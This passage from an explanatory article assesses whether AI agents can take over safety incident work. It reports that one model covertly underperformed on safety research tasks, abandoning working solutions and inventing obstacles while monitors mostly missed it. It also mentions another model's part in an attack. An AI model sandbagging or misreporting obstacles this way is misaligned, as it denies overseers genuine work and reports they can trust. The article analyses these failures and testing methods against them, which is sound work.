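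The reports of these two changes cover who manages the staff and who is responsible for which risk, but not how much time anyone spent on incidents. Neither change is therefore evidence that incidents took researchers away from planned studies.

### Can AI agents take over the load?

OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Models already do much of the searching for faults. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a way to find faults in ChatGPT that no existing test covers. Models called AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it through misaligned behavior. They group the results by theme, which should leave people with far fewer conversations to read.

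Diagnosis is harder to delegate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which resembles on-call work, but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

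An investigation consists of many such tasks, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If agents have an independent 46% chance of succeeding at each of five tasks, they will complete all five only 2% of the time. At 79% per task, that rises to 31%. Staff can improve these odds by checking each step and having the agents retry, but checking takes up researchers' time. The success rate doubled in seven months, so this may soon be less of a problem. But OpenAI's figures cover tasks that staff chose to hand over, and investigating a new kind of failure may be harder.

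Agents may also do poor work without disclosing it. OpenAI staff noticed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. The company then tested Astra on matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, according to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026). OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two versions.

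The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Incident work could raise similar doubts, because investigators often have to make a model misbehave again to study it.

If an agent openly refused the work, the investigators would lose some time but would know that it still needed doing. Covert underperformance is worse because a report of no further incidents looks the same whether the agent searched the old logs thoroughly or carelessly.

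A lab can test for this by hiding known incidents in the logs and counting how many the agent finds, though a capable agent might recognise the test. The lab can also use a model that doesn't show the gap. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious choice at OpenAI, took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is not safe to use for every investigation.

Stopping a suspicious run requires much less judgement than explaining it, so labs can automate the stopping sooner. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool introduced in November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Automation will probably relieve safety researchers of watching and stopping models before it relieves them of diagnosing incidents.
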